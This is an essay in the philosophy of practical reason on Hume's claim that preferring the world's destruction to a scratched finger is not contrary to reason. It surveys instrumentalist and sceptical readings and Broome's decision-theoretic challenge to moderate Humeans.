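Writers usually cite the finger example as a statement of instrumentalism, the view that practical reason requires people only to take suitable means to their ultimate ends, whatever those ends are. Philosophers credit Hume with this view so often that, as Millgram remarks, they use "Humean" to mean "instrumentalist". Many Hume scholars deny that he held it.

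If passions and actions cannot be contrary to reason because they are neither true nor false, then failing to take the means to one's end is not contrary to reason either. Suppose a man would destroy the world to protect his finger, forgetting that his finger is part of it. When reminded, he agrees that his finger would perish too and says he still intends above all to keep it unharmed, but he chooses the destruction anyway. Instrumentalists, and nearly everyone else, would call this irrational. But the man no longer has a false belief, so Hume's argument gives no obvious grounds for agreeing with them.

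Scholars who think Hume accepted this consequence call him a sceptic about practical reason, someone who holds that no action or preference is, strictly speaking, rational or irrational.

### The man who prefers his lesser good

Hume never discusses anyone quite like the man who has been reminded about his finger. His third example comes closest, where he says it is also not contrary to reason to "prefer even my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". Whether someone with this preference fails to take the means to his ends depends on what a "greater good" is.

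The American philosopher Jean Hampton (1954–1996) thought Hume's example of preferring a lesser good to a greater one was a case of failing to take the means to one's ends. According to Finlay's *Against All Reason?*, she takes the greater good to be the means to whichever end the person prefers more. On this reading, Hume says outright that people can fail to take the means to what they most want without going against reason. Finlay objects that this makes Hume contradict himself about whether such a failure is even possible.

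The more natural reading is that a person's greater good is whatever would be better for him on the whole. A man might admit that he would be much better off paying into a pension, but spend the money on a sports car. Even if he buys the car very efficiently, he is imprudent, but he has taken the means to the end he chose. Hume's explanation of the example suits this reading, because he says that circumstances can make us desire a trivial good more strongly than a greater one, and he doesn't mention means.

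Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, explains why prudence and taking the means are different requirements. She argues against the view, common among economists, that rationality is purely instrumental and also requires people to satisfy their own desires as fully as possible overall. The principle of taking the means does not specify what a person's ends should be, so it cannot require anyone to prefer the greatest overall satisfaction to the satisfaction of one strong desire. An instrumentalist can therefore accept Hume's third example, read as a denial that reason requires prudence.

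Korsgaard still reads Hume as a sceptic. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, reports her observation that Hume never recognises a case in which people who have made no mistake fail to take the means to their "own acknowledg'd ends". Her phrase echoes the third example, which on this reading is not such a case. She attributes the omission to Hume's account of ends. She argues that he identifies a person's end with what the person wants most, and that he appears to judge what people want most by what they actually do. The man who buys the car shows that the car was his end. By the same test, the man who destroys the world, knowing that this will destroy his finger too, shows that he did not most want to save his finger. Nobody could then knowingly fail to take the means to an end, and Korsgaard thinks that a principle nobody can break cannot be a requirement.

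The third example fits an instrumentalist Hume and a sceptical one equally well, so other passages have to decide between them.

### The case for an instrumentalist Hume

Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, finds in Hume a hierarchy of means. Arithmetic serves mechanics, the art of moving bodies "to some design'd end or purpose", and knowledge of causes in general serves the pursuit of pleasure and the avoidance of pain. In the *Enquiry*, Hume says that reason directs the impulses people get from appetite "by showing us the means of attaining happiness or avoiding misery". Piper concludes that for Hume acting rationally is satisfying one's desires, whatever they are, as efficiently as possible. She does not recommend this theory, because it allows a person to be perfectly rational in devoting his life to counting blades of grass (John Rawls's example) or in spending his evenings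 howling at the moon.

Her passages show that Hume thought we use reason to find the means to our ends, but not that he thought it irrational to ignore those means. Similarly, a timetable shows which train goes to Leeds, but a passenger who wants to go there doesn't contradict the timetable by staying on the platform.

Elizabeth Radcliffe defends a more modest instrumentalist reading, which Mason sets out. Radcliffe imagines a person whose feeling of disapproval leads her to believe that cruelty is vicious and that she ought to avoid it. The person works out that talking about her success in front of a certain friend would be cruel, and concludes that she ought not to do it. Radcliffe calls this practical reasoning because the conclusion can help cause the person to keep quiet, and she calls Hume's theory of it instrumentalist because the reasoning concerns means.

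But if the person boasts anyway, Radcliffe's Hume calls her less than virtuous, not irrational. Radcliffe treats prudence the same way, and says that insisting it is a requirement of rationality begs the question. Her Hume can therefore criticise the man with the sports car only for a defect of character. This seems a fair account of what Hume would say about both people. It also concedes most of what the sceptics claim, because on this account reason does not require people to take the means to their ends. Radcliffe and the sceptics disagree mainly about what should be called "practical reasoning".

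### The case for a sceptical Hume

Hume presents his line about reason being the slave of the passions as a conclusion, so Millgram argues that it must mean whatever Hume's arguments prove. If they prove anything, Millgram says, they prove that reasoning never reaches a practical conclusion, about means or ends. The slave metaphor fits this view better than it fits instrumentalism. If instrumentalism were true, reason would require a person who wants an end to want the means too, and slaves do not give their masters orders. Hume adds that false judgments make a passion unreasonable only "in a figurative and improper way of speaking".

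Millgram illustrates the result with a man who wants a persimmon and knows he can have one by reaching to the top of the refrigerator. He has no competing desire, yet he feels no inclination to reach for it. According to Millgram, the man is not irrational on Hume's view.

Defenders of the instrumentalist reading note that Hume says only that reason *alone* cannot produce action, which seems to leave room for reasoning that starts from a desire. Millgram replies that almost all reasoning has to start from something. If a desire could be a premise of practical reasoning, the need for one would not show that reason cannot produce action, just as the need for evidence does not show that reason cannot produce scientific conclusions. He concludes that Hume must mean that the step from desire and belief to action is not reasoning at all. Millgram makes this claim only about the *Treatise*, and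 suspects that Hume changed his mind about some of it while finishing the book.

Hampton reached a similar conclusion by asking what authority reason has over action. Kong (2013), in *Hume and Practical Reason*, quotes her as saying that in Hume's view "there are no rational standards of action". Hampton meant this partly as praise, because she thought Hume, unlike many modern instrumentalists, saw that even a rule about means is supposed to have an authority that is hard to fit into a purely scientific picture of the world.

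Korsgaard also argues from Hume's theory of causation. She holds that rational people are guided by seeing that an action is necessary, given their ends. Hume recognises only causal necessity, so he can say that a thirsty woman who knows where the tap is will walk over to it, but not that reason requires her to. Mason replies that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, since Hume could hold that people direct their actions well or badly by a standard other than rational necessity, such as virtue. Mason's reply is a good defence of Hume, but it does not show that he is an instrumentalist.

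Mintoff (1998), in *Hume and instrumental reason*, agrees that Hume's arguments rule out every kind of practical reason. He argues that the same arguments can start from assumptions at the core of modern instrumentalism, so instrumentalists cannot escape them by rejecting Hume's assumptions about what reason is. If he is right, nobody can use Hume's arguments to protect ultimate ends from rational criticism and still hold that reason requires taking the means to them.

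Sugden also denies that Hume was an instrumentalist, but he does not think this leaves a gap in Hume's theory, which he reads as a psychology of choice rather than a theory of rational choice. On this reading, Hume explains what people choose by the strength of their feelings and by whatever strengthens or weakens them. This fits the third example, where Hume simply reports that a trivial good can outweigh a greater one. Even some of Hume's followers read him this way. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, distinguishes "Humean" theories of practical rationality from Hume's own position, because Hume seems to Hubin not to have had such a theory.

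The text better supports the sceptical reading, at least in the *Treatise*, where Hume denies without qualification that actions can be reasonable or unreasonable.

### Whether Hume set limits on rational ends

Other readers think Hume did more than exempt ends from rational criticism. Some of them treat the finger passage as deliberate exaggeration by an author who enjoyed shocking people. Piper answers that they can't show that Hume loved to exaggerate merely by citing the passages they want to discount.

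A more serious proposal is that Hume supplies a standard for ends elsewhere in the *Treatise*. The usual candidates are the calm passions and the "steady and general view", the standpoint people take when they correct for their own interests and their closeness to the people involved. In *Hume's Metaethics*, a chapter of a later book, Piper names the moral philosopher Annette Baier (1929–2012) among those who look for rational limits on ends in Hume. José Luis Tasset, in *Humean Rationality* (2025), builds a similar case on Hume's "judicious spectator", an imagined impartial observer, and directs it against Rawls, who read Hume as a pure instrumentalist. Kong argues that Hume attacks the theoretical reason his opponents hoped to use to discover moral truths. She thinks he keeps a different kind of practical reason, which people use to develop their characters and put their shared values into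 words.

Piper replies that the relevant texts, taken together, count against these interpretations. If reason can only be a means to people's ends, it cannot also determine which ends they may have. Even the general appetite for good, which might seem to come from reason, arises in Hume's account "without any preceding thought or perception".

Piper seems right about reason in Hume's strict sense. Hume does have a standard for judging ends, and the woman who minds a scratch more than the end of the world fails it badly. Anyone who took up the general view would find her character harmful to everyone, herself included. But Hume says that people approve and disapprove from this standpoint by feeling, and he thinks they often mistake calm passions for reason. On these readings, he can therefore agree with the ordinary speaker who calls the woman unreasonable and still hold that her preference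 is not contrary to reason.

### Can a desire supply the requirement?

Whatever Hume believed, most philosophers today accept that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Many of them also accept something like Hume's view that requirements on action depend on what people want. Korsgaard, Hampton and others argue that these two beliefs conflict.

Suppose a woman wants to play the piano and knows that she must practise. The rule that connects her desire with practising is that she must take the means to her ends, whatever they are. This rule does not seem to come from her desire to play, or from any other single end, because it would apply equally if she wanted to learn Welsh instead.

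A Humean might answer that nearly everyone has a further, general desire to do whatever their ends require. Finlay, though a critic of the rationalists, grants that this answer fails. A person might lack this desire, but the requirement is supposed to bind everyone. The desire doesn't help even with those who have it. If the woman has it and still does not practise, she has failed to take the means to two ends instead of one, and the Humean would need yet another desire to explain what is wrong with that.

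So anyone who accepts that reason requires us to take the means to our ends seems to have accepted a requirement that does not come from desire. They can no longer dismiss a proposed requirement on ultimate ends just because it does not come from desire either.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard argues for the stronger conclusion that the requirement to take the means to one's ends exists only if other principles direct people to adopt certain ends. As Mason presents the reasoning, if taking the means were the only principle, calling something a person's end would mean only that the person is going to pursue it. Nothing follows from that about what the person *ought* to do, as Hume would insist. The person has a reason to take the means only if there was already some reason to pursue the end.

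This stronger conclusion depends on how one states the requirement. Finlay describes a man who sets out to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and finds that he can get one only by stealing it. Reason surely does not require him to steal, since he can give up the plan. For this reason several philosophers, Korsgaard among them, say that the requirement is to take the means *or* give up the end. Stated this way, it forbids only keeping an end while refusing to do what one believes necessary for it. A person can meet this requirement without having any reason for the end, just as people can avoid contradicting themselves without having good evidence for anything they believe. It is therefore hard to see why such a requirement could exist only if some ends were themselves required.

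Even if Korsgaard is right that reason requires some ends, we need more argument to show that caring about the world's survival is one of them. Her own attempt to find requirements on ends relies on a wider theory of agency.

### Finlay's reply

Finlay accepts that a requirement to take the means could not come from desire, and concludes that there is no such requirement. On his view, a genuine command of reason must be possible to disobey, and so plainly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He argues that every version of the requirement fails one condition or the other.

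A requirement to take the means to whatever one desires is easy to disobey but unreasonable. Suppose someone longs for world peace but believes that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population. Reason does not require this person either to start killing or to stop valuing peace. A requirement based on past resolutions is also unreasonable. Finlay imagines having resolved as a child never to make his own children eat vegetables. He is not irrational when he serves his daughter vegetables, even if he never formally cancelled the resolution.

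The reasonable version concerns what a person intends now. If people intend an end and believe that some action is necessary for it, they should intend the action or drop the end. Finlay thinks nobody can break this rule, because to intend an end, he says, is to intend whatever is necessary to bring it about. Someone who intends to spot the kitten on a dark floor, so as not to step on it, and believes he must turn on the light to do so, will direct his efforts towards the light switch. On Finlay's view, intending to turn on the light consists in directing one's efforts this way.

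Finlay has to explain away apparent counterexamples, such as the smoker who has resolved to quit but lights another cigarette. He says the smoker may be planning to quit tomorrow, in which case the smoker did not need to refuse this one. If the smoker had resolved never to smoke again from that moment, he abandoned the resolution when he lit up, though he may still wish he had kept it.

A review of the Pigden-edited collection that included Finlay's paper identifies a weak point in his argument. A person's efforts turn towards the light switch only if the person puts the intention and the belief together. This is the inference that the requirement calls for, and people can fail to make it. For example, a traveller may intend to catch the first train and believe that she must set an alarm, yet go to bed without connecting the two. Finlay can answer that such lapses may be failures of memory.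 This answer works less well if she has both thoughts clearly in mind and still doesn't set the alarm. He would then have to say that she no longer intends to catch the train. Perhaps she doesn't, but he could say this about any example, and the only ground for saying it about all of them is the theory in dispute, so he has not shown that the requirement is impossible to break.

Finlay does offer an attractive account of the other things people say about means. On this account, "you ought to practise" is short for "you ought to practise in order to play the piano". It recommends practice relative to that end, without implying that reason commands it. When people call someone irrational, Finlay suggests, they often mean that a passing urge has overcome a settled desire, as when a footballer commits a foul in a rage and loses his team the match. The woman who dreads the scratch would be irrational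 in this sense if a moment's panic had overcome her settled love of life, but not if her preference is calm and lasting.

### The two people in the finger example

The dispute matters most in the case of a man who chooses the destruction even after someone reminds him about his finger. If Piper's instrumentalist Hume is right, the man acts irrationally. The sceptical Hume can call him strange or dangerous but not irrational, and Radcliffe's Hume can criticise only his character. Sugden's Hume would leave his choice for psychologists to explain. Finlay would say that the man is mistaken about himself, and that he gave up his intention to save the finger when he chose the destruction.

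None of them gives grounds for calling the woman who simply minds the scratch more irrational. She takes the means to the outcome she prefers, so she meets the requirement even if it is genuine. An instrumentalist therefore cannot fault her, and a sceptic has no rational standard by which to do so. Only readers who find limits on ends in Hume can object to her preference, and on Hume's own account that objection comes from feeling.

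The man seems to commit a rational fault. If he does, attitudes can be irrational in combination even when none of them is false, which the *Treatise* does not allow. The woman might then be irrational too, if her preference clashes with something else she wants.

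## Testing the preference against the person's other preferences

The woman who would rather see the world destroyed than have her finger scratched presumably has other preferences too. She may like tea better than coffee, and she probably prefers a scratch to a broken leg. Even if none of these preferences is irrational on its own, it might still be irrational to hold them all together.

Philosophers who follow Hume disagree about whether a combination of preferences can be irrational. John Broome, a British philosopher and economist, distinguishes two positions at the start of *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Both hold that no single preference can be irrational, and Broome's first example is Hume's scratched finger. Extreme Humeans add no other requirement, so they allow any combination of preferences. Moderate Humeans think some combinations are irrational. For example, they think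 it irrational to prefer the action whose result one likes less when one doesn't care about the actions themselves. Broome credits Hume with this rule about means, though sceptical readers of the *Treatise* would dispute the attribution. Moderate Humeans also think that a person's preferences must be consistent with one another, whether or not any of them concerns means.

The moderate view is the usual one in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes the standard theory as a formal version of moderate Humeanism. The theory consists of a few rules about how preferences must fit together, and people may prefer whatever they like within those rules.

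### A cycle of preferences

The simplest consistency rule is transitivity. If a person prefers one thing to a second, and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third. Someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than cocoa must like tea better than cocoa.

Suppose a woman has these preferences:

- She prefers a scratched finger to the loss of a hand.
- She prefers the loss of a hand to the destruction of the world.
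- She prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

Nearly everyone would rather have a scratch than lose a hand, and would rather lose a hand than see the world end. By transitivity, anyone with those two preferences must also prefer the scratch to the end of the world. But this woman has Hume's preference instead, so her preferences form a cycle. Whichever of the three outcomes she picked, she would prefer another.

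Decision theorists often explain what is wrong with such a cycle by describing a "money pump", an idea that Filipović traces to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. Imagine that a demon is about to take the woman's hand. She pays him a penny to scratch her finger instead, a second penny to destroy the world instead of scratching her finger, and a third to go back to taking her hand. She has paid three pence to end up where she began, and the demon can charge her for the same three changes again.

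The money pump vividly illustrates the problem with the cycle, but does not fully prove that the cycle is irrational. Filipović points out that it works only on people who always trade up to what they prefer, not on those who stop at the first option they find acceptable. He also cites a review of more than a hundred studies that found no evidence that people who break the rules of decision theory lose money this way. Some philosophers deny that rational preferences must always be transitive. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. But most philosophers and economists accept transitivity as a requirement, and a moderate Humean who accepts it can call this woman irrational.

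It doesn't follow that the preference about the finger is the irrational part. She can escape from the circle by reversing any one of her preferences:

- She could come to prefer the scratch to the end of the world. Her order from best to worst would then be the scratch, the loss of a hand and the end of the world, as it is for nearly everyone.
- She could come to prefer the end of the world to the loss of a hand. Her order would then be the end of the world, the scratch and the loss of a hand.
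- She could come to prefer the loss of a hand to the scratch. Her order would then be the loss of a hand, the end of the world and the scratch.

All of these orders are transitive, and Hume's preference survives in two of them. Transitivity therefore provides no grounds for advising her to give up that preference, though most people would advise it. A critic might say that giving it up would disturb her other preferences least, since nearly everything else she wants depends on the world's surviving. This is a good argument if she wants to keep as many of her present preferences as she can. But she may care more about avoiding the scratch than about all the rest, and transitivity allows her to change her other preferences to fit.

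### How strongly she prefers it

Transitivity concerns only the order of a person's preferences. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice when the outcome is uncertain, also takes account of their strength.

The theory gives each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher the more the person favours that outcome. To find the expected utility of a gamble, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A rational person prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that theorists generally regard this as a requirement of consistency, like those that logic places on beliefs.

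Suppose a woman's utilities are 1 for nothing happening, 0.5 for the destruction of the world and 0 for a scratched finger. She must choose between certain destruction and a gamble in which either her finger gets scratched or nothing happens. If the chance of a scratch is 60%, the gamble's expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so she prefers destruction. She can coherently prefer destruction whenever the chance of a scratch is above 50%, prefer the gamble whenever it is below 50%, and be indifferent at 50%.

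These numbers represent her preferences among gambles, not how much the world is worth. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the numbers a thermometer assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water. The 0.5 means that she is indifferent between the options when the chance of a scratch is 50%.

Changing the utility of destruction to 0.99 or 0.01 leaves the order of her preferences the same, but it makes a large difference to what she will do:

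| Utility of destruction | She prefers certain destruction if the chance of a scratch is above | Chance of destruction she minds as much as a 1% chance of a scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 99% | about 1.01% |

If a scratch has a utility of 0 and avoiding both harms has a utility of 1, a woman who gives the end of the world a utility of 0.99 minds it far less than a scratch. She would choose it to avoid a 2% risk of a scratch. If she gives it a utility of 0.01, she minds the two almost equally and would accept a 98% risk of a scratch to save the world. She would still choose a 1% chance of the world ending over a 1% chance of a scratch, though her preferences may seem nearly normal because few scratches are 99% certain. Neither set of preferences violates expected utility theory.

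Expected utility theory causes trouble for people who have Hume's preference alongside ordinary ones. Suppose a woman likes picking blackberries, and goes picking although she has a one in ten chance of scratching her finger. Now replace the scratch with the end of the world, which she says she prefers to a scratch, and assume that a few blackberries would not make up for the scratch. The rest of the trip is unchanged, so the theory requires her to prefer this new trip to staying at home, even though it has a one in ten chance of ending the world. If she would refuse to go, as almost anyone would, her preferences are inconsistent. Most people who claimed to have Hume's preference would probably fail this test, though they could pass it by no longer being willing to risk a scratch for blackberries.

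The blackberry argument assumes that what happens on the nine harmless trips should not affect how she compares outcomes on the tenth. The French economist Allais challenged this kind of assumption with an example discussed in Baccelli and Mongin's *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021). One choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of 100 million, a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The other is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first case and the chance of 500 million in the second. No set of utilities fits both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain money implies that 11% of the utility of 100 million is more than 10% of the utility of 500 million, and the other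 choice implies that it is less.

A defender of both the choices and the theory might say that getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune is worse than simply getting nothing. If so, the gambles do not have the same outcomes, and the inconsistency disappears. Broome thinks this way of removing inconsistencies causes serious trouble for moderate Humeans.

### Broome's argument against moderate Humeans

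Broome imagines a man called Maurice who is choosing how to spend a holiday. Given a choice between Rome and home, Maurice stays at home because he finds cities boring. Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome because mountaineering frightens him. But between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay behind. His preferences form a cycle, yet he has a sensible explanation for each choice, so it is hard to call him irrational.

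The natural solution is to treat "staying at home" as two outcomes. Staying at home is merely comfortable when the alternative is Rome, but cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Maurice's preferences then no longer form a cycle, since his order from best to worst is a comfortable stay at home, Rome, mountaineering and a cowardly stay at home.

Redescribing outcomes in this way is often reasonable. Baccelli and Mongin discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a guest who takes the middle-sized piece of cake when there are three, but the smallest when the largest is gone. Out of politeness, she never takes the largest piece on the plate. But if the pieces are described only by their size, she seems to have changed her mind about which of the same two she prefers.

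But the same method can remove any cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She can say that A is one outcome when the alternative is B and a different outcome when the alternative is C. Her order is then A-instead-of-B, B, C and A-instead-of-C, and transitivity no longer rules anything out. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor whose only aim is a good return. Herb hates buying Fiat shares when he could have Volkswagen, and Volkswagen shares when he could have Renault, but likes buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. He can remove his cycle just as Maurice did.

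A woman who prefers a scratch to losing a hand, losing a hand to the end of the world, and the end of the world to a scratch seems to have circular preferences. But she can remove the circle by distinguishing two kinds of scratch. She might say that she would feel lucky to get a scratch instead of losing a hand, but would resent a scratch that she could have avoided by letting the world end. Her order from best to worst is then the lucky scratch, the loss of a hand, the end of the world and the resented scratch. She can keep all her preferences, because they no longer form a circle, and circularity was the only fault they seemed to have.

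To prevent this, Broome says, we must limit which differences between outcomes can count. He suggests two ways to do so. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, but rationality requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Either limit would clear Maurice of irrationality if staying at home really would be cowardly, since Broome thinks cowardice makes an outcome worse. Neither would probably clear Herb. The woman is a harder case, because Broome would have to decide whether a feeling of luck or resentment can make one scratch better than another that hurts just as much.

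Filipović illustrates this difficulty with a different version of Maurice, who would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly if he had just refused to climb one. It isn't obvious whether his feeling silly justifies treating staying home after refusing to climb as a different outcome from simply staying home. Broome's limit is therefore hard to apply, but moderate Humeans have a more basic objection to it. If rationality requires someone to be indifferent between two scratches, then preferring one is irrational whatever else she prefers, and moderate Humeans deny that any single preference can be irrational in this way.

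Broome concludes that moderate Humeans face a dilemma. If they reject every limit on how options can be redescribed, no pattern of choices breaks a rule, and their view becomes extreme. If they accept a limit, they must count some preferences as irrational in themselves, and they are no longer Humeans.

### Dreier's reply

In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier tries to save the moderate view by asking Maurice about choices he could never face. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative is Rome, because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative isn't Rome. But he can still imagine staying at home without cowardice and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. Dreier calls his answer a non-practical preference.

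Transitivity again constrains Maurice's preferences. He prefers a comfortable stay at home to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he must prefer a comfortable stay at home to mountaineering. If he does, his preferences are consistent. If he says he would rather go mountaineering even if nobody could think him a coward, his appeal to cowardice doesn't explain his cycle of preferences, and he is irrational by his own standards. Dreier's test is Humean because it depends only on what Maurice cares about.

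The test is quite demanding for the woman with the cycle, because she can pass it only if she really cares, to an extraordinary degree, about the difference between a lucky scratch and a resented one. She must prefer a scratch to the end of the world if she could feel lucky about the scratch, and she must prefer losing a hand to getting a scratch she resents. If she admits that the two scratches are the same to her and that she would never give up a hand to avoid one, then her redescription was only an excuse and the cycle remains.

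Mamou (2018) objects in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that passing Dreier's test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational. His first counterexample is Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Mauricette seems as reasonable as Maurice, but she fails the test he passes because she would rather go skiing than stay at home, even when the alternative to staying at home is Rome.

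This shows only that Dreier must split the right outcome. Mauricette's special feeling is about Rome, so he must distinguish Rome with homesickness from Rome without it. She then prefers Rome without homesickness to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome with homesickness. For these preferences to be transitive, she must also prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and she presumably does, since she loves the city.

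Mamou's other counterexample is Alanis, who is just like Mauricette except that she would prefer turning down Rome to stay at home over going mountaineering, because she would be so relieved not to be homesick. Alanis passes the test designed for Maurice, but Mamou thinks she passes it for the wrong reason, since her cycle comes from her feelings about Rome. This objection seems weak, because Alanis is as reasonable as Mauricette and so should pass the test. A test of consistency doesn't have to explain why someone has her preferences.

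Mamou anticipates that Dreier might test more of these imaginary preferences, and replies that this would be too much to ask of people before they make a choice. But a requirement of rationality need not be a procedure that people go through before each choice. Most people never check all their beliefs for contradictions, but they are still irrational to some extent if some of them conflict.

Filipović's better objection is that Herb could also pass the test. Herb might sincerely prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, and have every other imaginary preference that transitivity requires. His choices would look just as circular as before, and anyone whose choices look circular could have a matching set of imaginary preferences.

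Dreier can answer that transitivity is a weak requirement but not an empty one, because it still rules out people who have the cycle without the matching preferences. He can also say that Herb's case is less clear than it looks. If Herb wants nothing but a good return, it shouldn't matter to him which other shares were on offer, and he is irrational for preferring shares that he expects to earn less. If he also cares about the pairings for their own sake, he is very odd, but a Humean has already agreed that odd concerns are not irrational. Dreier's reply therefore saves a form of the moderate view, but it also means that observers can no longer tell from a person's choices alone whether she is irrational.

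### Mamou's defence

Mamou defends the moderate view differently. He argues that decision theory always starts from a description of the options that is supposed to include everything the person cares about. For example, in a textbook problem about drawing coloured balls from an urn for money, the reader assumes that the person cares about the money and not the colours. If she did care about the colours, the description of the options should have included them.

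On this view, Maurice cannot switch between descriptions to suit himself. His preferences are cyclic, and he is irrational, if "home, Rome and mountaineering" covers everything he cares about. But if he also cares about looking like a coward, that description was incomplete and his preferences were never cyclic. Decision theory does not settle which description is right, so Mamou proposes a separate theory of how people should represent their choices before they apply decision theory to them. He concludes that Broome made a category mistake by expecting moderate Humeans to regulate redescription, which is outside the scope of their view.

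Mamou is right that a person can't say she has left nothing out and then add something whenever she gets into difficulty. If the woman with cyclic preferences has told a friend that she minds only the pain of a scratch, she can't then remove the cycle by distinguishing lucky scratches from resented ones. But this only moves Broome's problem to the earlier stage of deciding which descriptions are allowed. If a description must include whatever the person cares about, and she may care about anything, then every cycle has some complete description that removes it. Filipović argues that a separate theory ruling out some of these descriptions would have to treat some of the person's concerns as irrelevant, and that theory alone would then be constraining her preferences. Mamou himself accepts that a general argument against Humeans might succeed at this stage. Moderate Humeanism is a view about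 rationality, so its defenders can't escape such an argument by saying it belongs to a different theory.

Mamou's defence also makes it harder to explain why transitivity matters. A swindler can run a money pump on Maurice even after the redescription. Maurice pays to exchange mountaineering for Rome, and then Rome for a comfortable stay at home. When the swindler offers him mountaineering again, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays to go. Broome replies that this is like stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him, because the offer takes away the comfortable stay at home that Maurice had paid for. If Broome is right, losing money this way is not a sign of irrationality. But in that case, Filipović (2023) argues in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, Humeans who adopt Mamou's defence can no longer use money pumps to justify the rules of decision theory.

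Bradley gives Broome a simpler reply. He agrees that transitivity can't constrain anyone's preferences unless some differences between outcomes don't count, but he denies that rationality has to decide which ones, because a person's own values can. In his example, someone committed to treating people impartially is inconsistent with her own values unless she is indifferent between two outcomes that differ only in which stranger gets hurt. Similarly, a woman who minds scratches only because they hurt must be indifferent between two scratches that hurt equally. Reason doesn't require her to have this attitude, but if she has it, she can't consistently have the cyclic preferences too.

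This is probably the best position for a moderate Humean, and Dreier's questions are a good way of finding out what a person values. On this position, transitivity doesn't constrain somebody who cares about every possible difference, but logic has a similar limitation. A man who says that it is raining and that it isn't can avoid contradicting himself by explaining that he meant two different towns. This doesn't leave people free to contradict themselves, because the explanation works only if he did mean two towns.

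### If Broome is right

But if none of these replies works, and rationality does require people to be indifferent between certain outcomes, then the principle that no single preference can be irrational is false. Nobody could then defend the preference about the finger simply by appealing to it.

The preference could still be faultless. Broome's argument requires indifference only between outcomes that don't differ in any way that could justify a preference, such as two equally painful scratches chosen when different alternatives were available. A scratched finger and the end of the world differ greatly, so no rule that Broome needs to keep transitivity from becoming empty requires the woman to be indifferent between them.

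To show that someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger has her preference the wrong way round, critics need a requirement to prefer the scratch. This is much stronger than a requirement to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only trivially. Broome's theory may offer a way to get the stronger requirement, since he counts differences according to whether they make an outcome better or worse, and the end of the world is surely worse than a scratch. But he would also need to claim that reason requires people to prefer what is better, which Hume denied when he said that a man may prefer his own acknowledged lesser good. A Humean could therefore accept every requirement of indifference that Broome's argument calls for and still agree with Hume about the finger, even if Broome would no longer call that view Humean.

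## Whether the preference would survive full information and reflection

A person's preferences can be consistent even if he has never thought hard about any of them. Many philosophers therefore propose a further test, by which a preference is defective if the person would lose it after learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly and reasoning well.

This test requires more than Hume's check for false beliefs. A man who has never wondered what the end of the world would involve has no false beliefs about it, so he passes Hume's check despite his ignorance. Another man may be able to say that some eight billion people would die without appreciating what that means. Someone else may know everything about scratches and still dread them out of habit, like the woman in Hubin's example who has come to want to turn on taps for its own sake. Any of these people might want something different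 after proper thought, and under this test, that would count against what they want now.

Humeans can accept some forms of this test, because it can be applied without assuming which ends are good, by considering only what the person would still want after learning the facts and reflecting. Which preferences it can rule out depends on where the reflection starts and what could make a preference disappear.

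### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The American philosopher Richard Brandt (1910–1997) called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, quotes his description of it as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the patient calls the relevant information to mind repeatedly and vividly. This information may come from the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. It is relevant if thinking about it would have a specific effect on the patient's desires. The reflection is "value-free", so nobody may tell the patient that a desire is wicked or childish.

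Suppose the woman in the finger example dreads scratches because she nearly died of an infected cut when she was six. Brandt would have her compare that cut with an ordinary scratch many times, and also picture what would happen to her friends and her street if the world ended. He would call her original preference irrational if her dread faded until she would rather take the scratch, but he would have to call it rational if she still minded the scratch more than the end of the world. This procedure starts from whatever desires she has, and it isn't guaranteed to remove any of them.

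Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare compare Brandt's theory with Hume's sentence about the finger. They list kinds of desire that seem open to criticism, including childish, whimsical and self-destructive ones. Brandt's test probably works well for many childish desires, since people often lose them by thinking about them. But under the test a childish desire is open to criticism only if it would fade in this way, so one that persisted would pass.

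This makes the test an odd measure of rationality, because it measures how a desire responds to facts, and a desire can respond badly or not at all. A man who enjoys sausages might permanently lose his appetite for them if he repeatedly pictured how a factory makes them, although he had made no mistake in liking them. A woman's terror of house spiders might be so deep that no information about them could shift it, and the terror would then be rational by Brandt's definition.

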